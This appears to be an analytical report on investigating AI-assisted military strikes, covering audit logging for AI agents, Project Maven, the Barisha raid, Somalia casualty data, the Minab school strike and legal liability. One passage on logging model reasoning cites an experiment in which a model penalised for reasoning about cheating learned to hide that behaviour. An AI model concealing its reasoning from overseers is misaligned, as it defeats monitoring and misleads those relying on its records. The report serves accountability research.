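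Even full logs don't make the cause obvious. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of logs from failed tasks in which several AI agents worked together. The best of three initial automated methods identified the step that caused the failure in only 14.2% of cases. Later tools may do better, and a human investigator with weeks to examine one strike has other sources, including witnesses. But an armed force shouldn't assume it can store full logs and rely on software to find the cause later.

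### Records that make a replay possible

In a replay, investigators put the original inputs through the original software and compare the result with what people saw and did. For each proposed target, they would need:

- the images, reports and database entries that the software used, saved as they were at the time;
- the version and settings of every model, and of the code that connects them;
- the full prompt, including standing instructions that the user doesn't see;
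- the output, with any confidence score;
- what the screen displayed, and where the target stood in any ranking;
- how long each person spent on the target and which documents they opened;
- who approved, refused or overrode what, and why.

The saved inputs are particularly easy to lose. If staff correct a database entry after a strike and the system keeps only the current version, a replay will run on the corrected data and hide either an error the model may have made or the fact that the original data were wrong.

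Researchers have built much of the necessary technology for civilian AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that stores eight kinds of information about each action: what the model proposed, which automatic rules checked it, who approved it, what actually ran, what changed, which sources the model used, which software versions were running, and which other agent requested it. The approval record includes the text the approver saw, but a targeting version would also have to record how long the approver spent and which documents they opened.

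Each entry also contains a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone later alters or deletes an entry, the codes no longer match. In tests on simulated tasks, the recorder detected every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries, with no false alarms. It added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per action. If each of some 13,500 strikes in Iran had involved 1,000 recorded actions, the added data would come to about 7 gigabytes, not counting images and documents. Neither delay nor storage is therefore a good reason not to keep the log, though storing the images would take far more space.

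The structure of the log also saves investigators time. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched for actions that one agent had delegated to another, every entry their recorder returned was relevant, compared with about one in 13 results from an ordinary text search. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes logging, which helps engineers fix faults, from auditing, which produces evidence for someone who has to judge a dispute. It proposes one record per decision, to which every part of the system adds what it did. In targeting, a single record would cover a building from nomination to strike, instead of separate logs at the intelligence agency, the headquarters and the software company.

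*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping such a record consistent. For the Maven Smart System, that is presumably the Pentagon office in charge of it, with Palantir's help. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, as *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, but the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

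Sources disagree on whether to store a model's written reasoning. The Singapore document recommends it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and suppliers' contracts may prohibit logging it. The case for keeping it is stronger for a strike that killed people, since it could show that the model had detected a school sign and discounted it. But investigators should check it against other evidence, because it may not reflect what the model did. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, and the model learned to hide the behaviour.

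Even a log that cannot be altered may be incomplete, because no recorder is certain to capture every event. An officer who decides after a phone call, for example, leaves no trace in the software. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) says that logging can support human oversight but doesn't fulfil that duty by itself.

A much simpler step would have helped in al-Rawi's case. According to Airwars, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US military, already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. If staff had to copy such a notice into the target folder and the strike report, the military could at least say which strikes involved AI.

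### Barisha: a correct detection and a disputed judgment

On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*, drawing on Manson's book, that Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The vehicle was a van carrying three men. Two, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. The third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right hand. He says they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press.

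The Pentagon maintains that the men were enemy combatants who ignored warning shots. The American radio network NPR sued for the military's file and described it in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). At 11:26 p.m. the van approached an intersection where US forces had just fought and turned towards troops about 344 metres away. It drove 165 metres before anyone tried to stop it. An aircraft then fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of it. Even at 15 miles per hour, the driver had only two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. The van kept moving, and the aircraft hit it.

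A pilot took a second explosion as a sign that weapons were on board, but the Pentagon's reviewers couldn't determine what had exploded. An analyst recommended a top-secret supplement explaining why the military considered the men combatants. Central Command has found no record that anyone wrote it. The reviewers doubted the accounts NPR had gathered but apparently didn't contact Barakat. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's reporting and, as Shabibi notes, never released the results.

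If Manson's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road. The dispute is over the judgment that the van was hostile. Even a perfect detector would have found the same van, so correcting the model would not have changed the outcome, but giving the driver more time to stop might have. Larry Lewis told NPR that he considers the case a misidentification, and that forces often read a failure to respond to warnings as a threat.

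Investigators should ask both whether the software made an error and what would have happened without it. Without Maven, the van might have gone unnoticed and driven past, or it might have come closer to the troops, who could have fired on it anyway. Maven may therefore have been a cause of the deaths without making an error.

Barisha also shows how easily a file can leave out the software. According to NPR, the military's report says that troops saw the van. NPR's long account of the report never mentions Maven, whose role became public only in 2026, seven years after the raid. Someone who read only the file would have had no reason to ask what the software had displayed, such as whether it marked a vehicle or suggested a threat.

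Better detection helps mainly when the missing fact is something a camera can show, so the case also weakens a common argument for AI. Kraus quotes a Maven team member who claimed that the ten Afghans killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if AI had been analysing the drone video. But the crews in Kabul, too, misjudged someone they could already see.

### Somalia: harm across many strikes

A single case can show how an error happened, but not how common it is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) separates reconstructing an incident from finding patterns across many, and says that both are still at an early stage for AI. Military researchers have more experience with finding patterns. Crootof cites experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification had caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan.

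The closest thing to such a study for Maven appeared in November 2026. Namir Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when, by Manson's account, Maven reached the American special forces at Baledogle airbase. The Intercept published the study as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The first three rows below are as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last follows from them:

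| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths comes from the rise in the number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to more strikes, and about 19 to more deaths per strike.

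The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. It rests on the difference between about 9 of 64 strikes (1 in 7) and about 31 of 153 (1 in 5). With numbers this small, a difference at least that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time if the risk had not changed.

But in March 2017 President Trump had also designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) reports that strikes then increased dramatically and that the directive reportedly weakened protections for civilians. Before the directive, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The Intercept adds that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes and that the military used more private contractors. In The Nation's *Death From Above*, a senior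 Somali security official says there wasn't enough intelligence on the ground to justify the strikes.

The looser rules came nine months before Maven, so they fall inside the study's "before" period. One check is to divide that period at March 2017. If strikes and deaths had already jumped by the summer, the rules are the better explanation. If they rose only after December, the case against Maven is stronger but still not conclusive.

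December 2017 is also a doubtful starting date. According to Kraus, the operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found it sometimes helpful, although more than half of its detections were wrong. Some of the 153 strikes therefore probably involved no AI. If Maven made strikes more dangerous, counting those strikes as AI-assisted would understate the effect.

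The counts are uncertain too. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* points out that some Airwars entries infer an American role from Somali government references to international partners, and so almost certainly attribute some other forces' strikes to the United States. It says such references are "no longer" a reliable sign of an American role, so the problem may be smaller for the years in Shabibi's study. The official figures are hardly more reliable. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from hundreds of airstrikes and raids over more than a decade.

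Shabibi finds no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample of strikes while the Pentagon rarely discloses which ones used it. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but nobody can check that claim without knowing which strikes used AI. The study gives some reason to doubt that Maven made the Somali campaign safer overall, but it is weak evidence that the software caused the additional deaths.

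AI can also increase harm without any of the five errors. Maven was meant to find more targets and speed up strikes. If it did so in Somalia, some of the 35 deaths that correspond to the larger number of strikes could be due to the software, even if every label was correct and every approval followed the rules. An investigator who examines strikes one at a time would miss this effect.

A better study would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same country, in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon could probably do this for the early years because, by Kraus's account, Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, presumably not all at once. The comparison would be much harder for the Iran war, where Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus. Investigators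 could still compare strikes within that war by the age of the intelligence, the model version or the time reviewers spent, if the military kept those records.

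## The Minab school strike, examined step by step

The public probably knows more about the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, than about any other wrongful strike of the Iran war. Hardly any of this information comes from the Pentagon, which has not published its inquiry. Anyone can check the satellite images of the site, and researchers have named most of the dead. But the evidence about what happened inside the American military comes mostly from unnamed officials. Different news organisations may have spoken to the same few people, so reports that agree do not necessarily confirm each other independently.

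### The morning of 28 February

The 28th was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40, according to AP, which reconstructed the morning from videos, satellite images and interviews. Teachers in Minab decided to send the children home and called their parents. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close.

Accounts differ on when the missiles hit. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45. In testimony collected by Airwars (2026), a teacher who survived put it at about 11:16. A father interviewed for The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* said he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting at the front door when the attack began. The first social media posts about the attack appeared shortly after 11:30, which fits the later times better.

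The number of missiles is uncertain too. Airwars counts at least two, and several survivors describe two. A spokesman for Iran's education ministry said three attacks hit the school, and the father heard three or four large explosions. AP couldn't establish a number for the school, but it found that munitions struck at least five buildings in the compound, so some of the explosions the father heard may have been next door. Survivors' estimates of the gap between the first two blasts range from a few seconds to just under a minute. Even if an operator had seen children running out after the first missile, they would have had almost no time to divert the second.

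Iranian state media have given several death tolls. The Post quoted at least 175 dead in March, and AP quoted 168. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July CNN report by Cohen, quoted 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182. CNN's figure of 168 is probably the total number of dead rather than the number of children, because on 9 April the prosecutor of Minab County corrected the earlier total of 168 dead to 156, including 120 students and a six-month-old fetus. The best available count is from Airwars, because outsiders can check it name by name. Airwars has since identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or under, and AP gives the group's upper estimate as 168.

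The missiles were almost certainly American. The New York Times verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. Israel says it had no part in the strike. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), the Times article as run by the Oman Observer, attributes the damage to a precision strike. The Post's sources said the building was on an American target list. The missiles therefore seem to have hit the building planners selected, and the mistake was in selecting it.

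It is less clear what the planners thought the building was. One of the Post's sources said they had identified it as a factory. Another knew that an arms depot in the same area was a target but couldn't say whether somebody had confused the two. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told the Times only that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had coded the school building as a military target. These accounts imply different mistakes. The record may have been out of date, still describing a former military building, or it may have been wrong from the start because it put a neighbouring depot's label on the school.

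### The links in the chain

At several points somebody could have noticed the school. The table gives the evidence for each of them and the answer to the counterfactual test from the previous section:

| What should have happened | Evidence on what did happen | Would the missiles still have hit the school? |
|---|---|---|
| The targeting database shows the building's current use | Satellite images document the change; unnamed officials describe the outdated record | Almost certainly not |
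| The analyst's note of 2019 reaches the database | Unnamed officials say it did not | Probably not |
| Commanders act on warnings about old intelligence | Unnamed officials say they did not | Probably not |
| Reviewers compare old and new images before the strike | Unknown | Probably not |
| Staff have enough time for each target | The number of targets is public; unnamed officials describe its effect | Unclear |
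| Staff do not rely on Maven to find stale data | Unnamed officials say some did | Unclear |
| Any language model involved handles the file correctly | Unknown whether a model was involved | Unknown |

### The building and its record

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Times found that a fence went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, that watchtowers near the building disappeared, and that the school got three public entrances. The Post dates the dividing wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that also examined commercial satellite images and found that the construction was apparently finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows a soccer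 pitch, playground markings and brightly painted walls. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

The school still had ties to the Guard. According to AP, it was inside the same outer walls as the base. It belonged to a network of more than 30 schools for the children of families close to the Guard or other state institutions, though some pupils were local children from the Baluch minority. These ties may help explain why an analyst glancing at the compound would see a single military site. They don't make the school a lawful target, because officers' children are civilians. On 10 March Hegseth alleged that Iran was firing missiles from schools. When the Post asked for more information, his office referred it back to his remarks.

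The US did not update its record when the building changed. The DIA maintains a database of thousands of possible targets, each with a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for this one. Nobody has publicly established which, and an investigator would need to settle this early. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays reporting by the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg, the underlying database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. Iran's navy was also a low priority for the DIA, which had concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

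The Decoder, citing the New York Times, also reports that the images used for the target were seven years old. If so, their age can't fully explain the mistake, because an image from 2019 would already have shown the separate entrances and the play area. Either somebody looked at a picture of a school and kept the military label, or people relied on the written record and hardly looked at the picture.

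Correcting the record would have been the surest way to prevent the strike. Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school. But US forces would probably still have bombed the base next door on a school morning, and some children might have been hurt. A partial correction might also have left other civilians at risk. Airwars says the missiles also hit an adjacent pharmacy and killed a technician there. The Post found that walls separating a medical clinic from the surrounding buildings appeared only in 2022, so a 2019 update could have removed the school from the list and left the clinic on it.

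Bad records led to a similar mistake long before the Maven Smart System existed. In 1999 the CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and American aircraft bombed it, killing three Chinese citizens. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

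### The note of 2019

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noted that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, according to press reports summarised in U.S. Senate (2026), a letter from 25 Democratic senators to Hegseth and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command. The analyst reportedly entered the remark in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the database that staff use to develop targets. The reports also say that others reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

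An unnamed US official gave AP much the same account, adding that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school. The note isn't public. Its wording matters because later reviewers would have learned much less from "possible new walls" than from "this is now a primary school".

In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia asks why the school stayed on the list for years "after American intelligence warned that it should be removed" (Kaine, 2026). The press accounts describe only a remark in a separate tool, and the analyst who wrote it may not have known that the building was on a target list. If the analyst did warn the people responsible, they ignored the warning. Otherwise, the main failure lies with whoever let the two systems remain unconnected.

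Even if the tool had been connected to the database, someone would still have had to read the note and correct the record. Suppose three reviewers looked at the site after 2019, and each had an even chance of correcting the record after seeing the note. The chance that all three would have left it unchanged is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The real number of reviews is unknown, and the later reviewers might have copied each other's conclusions. Still, several reviewers would probably have done better with the note than without it.

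The reviews need as much explanation as the missing connection. Reviewers could have found the school without the analyst's note by checking a current image or Google Maps. If they only confirmed that a building still stood at the listed coordinates, each review made the entry look more reliable without testing what the building was used for. Kaine's first two questions are about how analysts can report a concern about a target and how staff must then review it.

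### Warnings about old intelligence

On 7 July CNN reported, citing three sources, that senior military officials had received messages saying that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of the sources told CNN that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

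No alert has become public, and it isn't clear how many there were or whether any was attached to the Minab entry rather than to the list as a whole. If 900 of 1,000 targets carried the same warning, a commander would have learned almost nothing from it about this building in particular, but would have had a strong reason to recheck the list or to begin the war with the targets backed by recent intelligence.

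A recheck would probably have found the school if it included a satellite image from any of the previous eight years. The work also looks manageable. Comparing an old image with a recent one for 1,000 targets, at 15 minutes each, would take 250 hours, or about six analysts working a 40-hour week. Even at the three hours per target assumed earlier for a thorough check, 75 analysts could have finished in a week. The senators point out that the administration spent weeks planning the war, while The New Arab reports that analysts were unable to update all the information before the strikes began. Both may be true, because the full target list was probably much longer than the first day's.

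Commanders could also have postponed the strike on the building. According to the Times's analysis, US forces hit the naval base again within about two hours of the first strikes. Unless planners believed something urgent was inside, waiting a day or two to hit one building would have put them at little disadvantage.

### A thousand targets in a day

Bloomberg's sources said that the pace of the opening attack, with more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, left less time for further checks. The missiles hit the school less than two hours after the war began, so the building was almost certainly part of the opening plan, and any review of it must have taken place before the first day. The sources' explanation is still plausible, because the demand for a long opening list could have shortened that review, but it can't apply to the speed of operations once the war had begun.

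How much time staff had to check the building depends on when it was added to the target list. A former senior defence official told the Post that he would be surprised if it hadn't already been on one, since the United States had prepared for a war with Iran for decades. Another person familiar with the planning said that staff added hundreds of locations in the last weeks, but this person did not know whether the school was one of them. The military had years to check an old entry but may have had very little time to check a late one. If the school was added late, somebody must have taken it from the old record without asking why it had not been on the list before.

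It is also unclear how much checking there was. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but not whether it asked intelligence agencies for the optional vetting described in the Joint Chiefs' doctrine. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip that step on the first day of a new campaign, but three people familiar with vetting told the Post that older targets may not have had an updated review. No public account identifies who approved the school as a target. According to the Post, a three-star commander usually gives that approval, though a sensitive site can require approval from someone more senior. Nobody seems to know whether reviewers asked for a computer vision comparison of old and new images in the 48 hours before the strike.

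With a shorter opening target list, the staff might have caught the mistake, or a building of modest importance might not have been on the first day's list. But commanders who bypassed warnings about old intelligence might have spent the extra time on something else.

### What staff expected of Maven

According to Torpey's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, officials involved in the Pentagon's review said that some staff at Central Command had relied too heavily on the AI in the Maven Smart System. Some users expected it to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence on a target, though it isn't clear why. Staff entered the Minab site under its old description, along with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on the target list, which had once taken hours, took minutes.

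This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. Bloomberg's sources say staff waited for a warning that never came, while CNN's say commanders received warnings and ignored them. The alerts may have appeared in the platform where staff develop targets but not carried over into Maven, so that people who worked only in Maven saw an entry with no warning. Or senior officers may have received a general message about the list that the staff below them never heard about. No public report confirms either explanation. An investigator could test both by checking which screens displayed the alerts, and to whom.

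If Maven had flagged the record as old, some operators would have looked again, because they trusted the software. But their superiors had reportedly already bypassed similar warnings, so a flag might have saved the school only if the person who saw it had the authority to hold the target back.

Without Maven, the strike might still have happened. The outdated record existed independently of the software, and a staff working with spreadsheets could have made the same mistake, as the planners of the Belgrade strike did with paper maps. But that staff could hardly have prepared as many targets for the first day, and would not have had a program to rely on for finding inconsistencies. Reliance on Maven was a cause of the strike if the staff would otherwise have checked images by hand, but it made no difference if they would have trusted the database anyway.

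### Claude, Grok and other models

Claude's role in this target, if any, is unknown. Officials told the New York Times in March that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti says Claude scans and summarises documents. The Decoder repeats a much stronger claim, that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That number is close to the total that US forces struck, so it may be the output of the whole system rather than of Claude alone.

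*Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government acknowledged in a court filing that Grok was also used for strikes on Iran. The filing defended a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. The acknowledgement concerns the campaign as a whole, so it doesn't establish that Grok was involved in the Minab strike.

A language model could have contributed to the strike without making an error. If the file described the site as a naval facility, an accurate summary would have repeated that description and perhaps made it sound more certain by omitting the date. A model might also have had access to the analyst's note or the school's website and left them out, which would be a more serious fault. Investigators would need the full logs described earlier to distinguish these cases. Those logs should also show whether anyone used a language model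 on the file.

### The competing explanations

Four accounts of the cause have circulated since March:

| Account | Who it comes from | Claimed cause | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, March | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign | People missed visible changes and public information | Why later checks did not catch the mistake |
| New York Times, March | Officials briefed on the preliminary inquiry | Human error with old data, and probably not new technology | Who failed to verify the data |
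| Bloomberg, September | Officials involved in the Pentagon's review | Bad intelligence, old images and over-reliance on Maven | Why staff expected Maven to find stale records |
| Palantir, September | A company spokesperson | Deficient data, for which the company is not responsible | What users had learned to expect of the software |

The first three mostly agree. People created the outdated record and failed to correct it, and the September account adds a reason nobody caught it in the last weeks. The conclusion that humans, "not AI", were to blame is therefore too strong if it means the software had no influence. That conclusion came less than three weeks after the strike, before the reports on the analyst's note, the bypassed warnings and the expectations of Maven. The officials who briefed the Times had considered whether AI models were to blame, which is a narrower question than whether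 people checked less because they had Maven.

Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people, and because a closer look at the images or an internet search would have found the school. He's probably right about what such tools could do, but the military had AI in the process and still hit the school. AI might have helped by comparing images or looking up the address, but no public account shows that anyone used it for this. Maven reportedly sorted and ranked what was in the file. The case is consistent with arguments for using more AI to check targets and for relying less on AI to produce them.

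Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. No public evidence contradicts the company on this, and the former officials in O'Connor's article also say that the AI-supported systems largely performed as programmed. In its denial, Palantir didn't address whether training or sales demonstrations had led users to expect more. After the strike, it added a feature that looks for inconsistent intelligence, so such a check was evidently possible, but this doesn't show that anyone had ordered one earlier.

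The outdated record is the best-supported cause so far, since every serious account includes it and satellite images confirm that the site had changed. Over-reliance on Maven is a plausible contributing cause, but the only public evidence for it comes from unnamed sources in one news investigation. There is no public evidence that a model misidentified the school by itself.

### The Pentagon's inquiry

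Some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to Bloomberg's sources. The military normally assesses the results of a strike in three stages. Within a week it had finished the first two, which cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit the intended target, and they indicated that the United States was responsible. By 12 March it had opened a formal investigation, which would take months and include interviews with everyone from planners to those who carried out the strike, according to an NPR report on Michigan Public (2026). A general from outside Central Command, whom the Pentagon has not named, led the investigation.

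President Trump had already said that Iran was responsible, and then that he didn't know enough about it. In June he told reporters that "mistakes are made", according to NTD's *Senators Seek to Tie Hegseth’s Travel Funding*. About two weeks later he said "I don't think it was us", and in July he doubted there could be a conclusive report. Investigators would contradict the president if they confirmed the preliminary finding, though his statements are not evidence about the strike.

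Lawmakers say that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report to Central Command in April. An AP article on WOKV says the report was probably completed in May, which could refer to a later version. Central Command kept the report for review. A US official told Cohen that the command needed to investigate further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the military. In May, Cooper told a Senate committee that there was one active investigation into civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions, according to The Intercept (2026). If Minab was the only case under investigation, outsiders cannot tell from the inquiry whether the same outdated database led to other wrongful strikes.

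The third stage of the assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources called this delay unprecedented after a strike of this importance. The US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that stage and had to be independent of every agency that might have had a role in the strike. That concern is reasonable, since the DIA had supplied the outdated record. But the sources said the review and the investigation could have gone ahead together, with the DIA's analysis serving as evidence and someone else deciding who was at fault.

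One source suspected another motive, that senior leaders did not want a repeat of 2025, when a third-stage DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. Hegseth later dismissed the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse. This is one insider's reading of the leaders' motives, though the sequence of events makes it believable.

Congress has repeatedly asked for the findings. More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth in March about the role of Maven and other AI tools in identifying the site, but the Pentagon had not answered publicly by September. In June, a Senate draft of the annual defence bill would have limited Hegseth's office to 25% of its travel budget until it delivered the Minab investigation and other overdue material. On 13 July, the 25 senators asked for the complete report, an unclassified version for the public,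 a plan to prevent a recurrence, and a briefing, all within a week. Kaine sent seven questions on 24 July, with a deadline of 14 August. He asked where the report was in the review process, who still had to sign it, and what criteria they were using to judge it.

Pressure also came from a Republican senator, Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who sits on the armed services and intelligence committees. He told AP that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report. In September a UN fact-finding mission published its own inquiry, which found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime.

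Officials told Bloomberg in September that the Pentagon's full report had been nearly complete for months. In mid-October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Hegseth said on 20 October that the investigation was continuing and that the results would come out "when the time comes", according to RIA Novosti's *Хегсет* (2026). By early December, a month after the elections, the Pentagon had published nothing. By contrast, it admitted its mistake within 19 days of the 2021 Kabul strike.

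The delay also affects the forces still fighting. Cohen's sources said in July that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with people involved in the strike, so that only a handful of officers could read them. Other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran at the time, and they might have learned from the interviews which entries in their own lists to distrust.

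## Assigning responsibility to commanders, states and companies

A person, a state and a company can all be responsible for the same wrongful strike, but the test is different for each. A criminal court has to establish what a particular person knew or intended. A state can owe reparation even if none of its soldiers committed a crime. A company that supplied careless work may still be almost impossible to sue in an American court.

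### What a person must have known or intended

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge. An officer who aims at a civilian building, sincerely believing it is a naval depot, intends to hit the building but not to attack a civilian object. Under Article 32, a mistake like this rules out guilt if it means the officer lacked the required intent, and the mistake does not have to be reasonable.

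Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully" instead, and lawyers disagree about what it covers. An officer who attacks a clinic acts with intent if they know it is a clinic, recklessly if they know there is a substantial risk that it is and attack without checking, and negligently if they never consider the possibility but a careful officer would have. Hardly anyone thinks negligence is enough for this war crime, so the dispute is about whether recklessness is.

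*Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) collects the legal authorities for counting recklessness as wilful. The ICRC's study of customary law includes recklessness. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese wrote in 1999 that a court may convict someone who shells a town at a high and unjustifiable risk to civilians, even if that person did not want to kill them. In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal ruled in the Galić case that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The wording of the Rome Statute supports the narrower reading, as does the practice of the US military, which generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately.

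The argument that recklessness is enough for criminal liability is fairly strong under customary law, but the precedents involve conduct quite different from a database error. Stanislav Galić commanded the forces that shelled and sniped at Sarajevo during the siege, and the city could not have been mistaken for a military base. No international court seems to have convicted an officer for relying on an outdated record.

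A commander who approves a long target list makes one decision, and it seems better for courts to judge that decision than to look at each target separately. Suppose a commander approves 900 targets, knowing that about 1% of the records behind them are wrong. The risk for any one building is 1%, which a court might not call substantial. But the commander should expect to hit about nine protected sites, and the chance of hitting none is about 1 in 8,500 (0.99 to the 900th power). If courts looked only at single targets, faster targeting could multiply wrongful strikes without anyone being reckless about any of them.

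Any long bombing campaign is almost certain to include some errors, and they can't all be crimes. For a commander to be criminally responsible, the risk of error therefore has to be unjustifiable as well as known. The best evidence that it was unjustifiable would be an easy check that the commander knew about and skipped.

### Command responsibility and American military law

A commander who fails to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes can also be guilty of them. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander should have known about the crimes, but a civilian superior must have known or "consciously disregarded information" that clearly indicated them. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, Just Security, 2026) applies the civilian test to commanders in the Minab case and concludes that they are unlikely to meet it. A general would instead face the broader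 military test.

The difference may not matter much, because command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. If the analysts and planners were merely careless, they committed no war crime that their commander failed to prevent. Also, neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration, but that might also expose its own officials to prosecution.

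American personnel are more likely to face American military law, which has no list of war crimes. Prosecutors charge ordinary offences such as murder, so the same provision covers a soldier who kills a spouse at home and one who kills a prisoner of war. Involuntary manslaughter requires only culpable negligence, but Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer whom Kumar cites, considers such offences a poor fit for targeting. A separate federal statute on war crimes also covers civilians. It excludes collateral damage and deaths from a lawful attack, and lets the Secretaries of Defense and State give their views on a prosecution.

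Orenstein considers the most realistic charge to be dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the military code. Prosecutors would have to prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but not that the accused intended to hit a civilian object.

The charge applies only to uniformed personnel, so a civilian analyst at the DIA could not face it. It also requires a duty assigned to a particular person. If the rules said only that "the staff" should keep records current, each officer could reply that it was someone else's job. A rule that makes a named post responsible for confirming a building's current use would prevent some errors and give a prosecutor a specific duty on which to base the charge.

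### The Kunduz hospital strike

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (Doctors Without Borders) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Its crew was looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized. The aircraft had moved away from its planned position because of a missile threat, and its targeting system pointed to an empty field. The crew then searched for a building that matched a verbal description and chose the hospital.

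General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, said afterwards that the system pointed to the correct building once the aircraft returned to its original orbit, but the crew kept relying on the description. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, where nobody noticed that the coordinates matched a hospital on the no-strike list.

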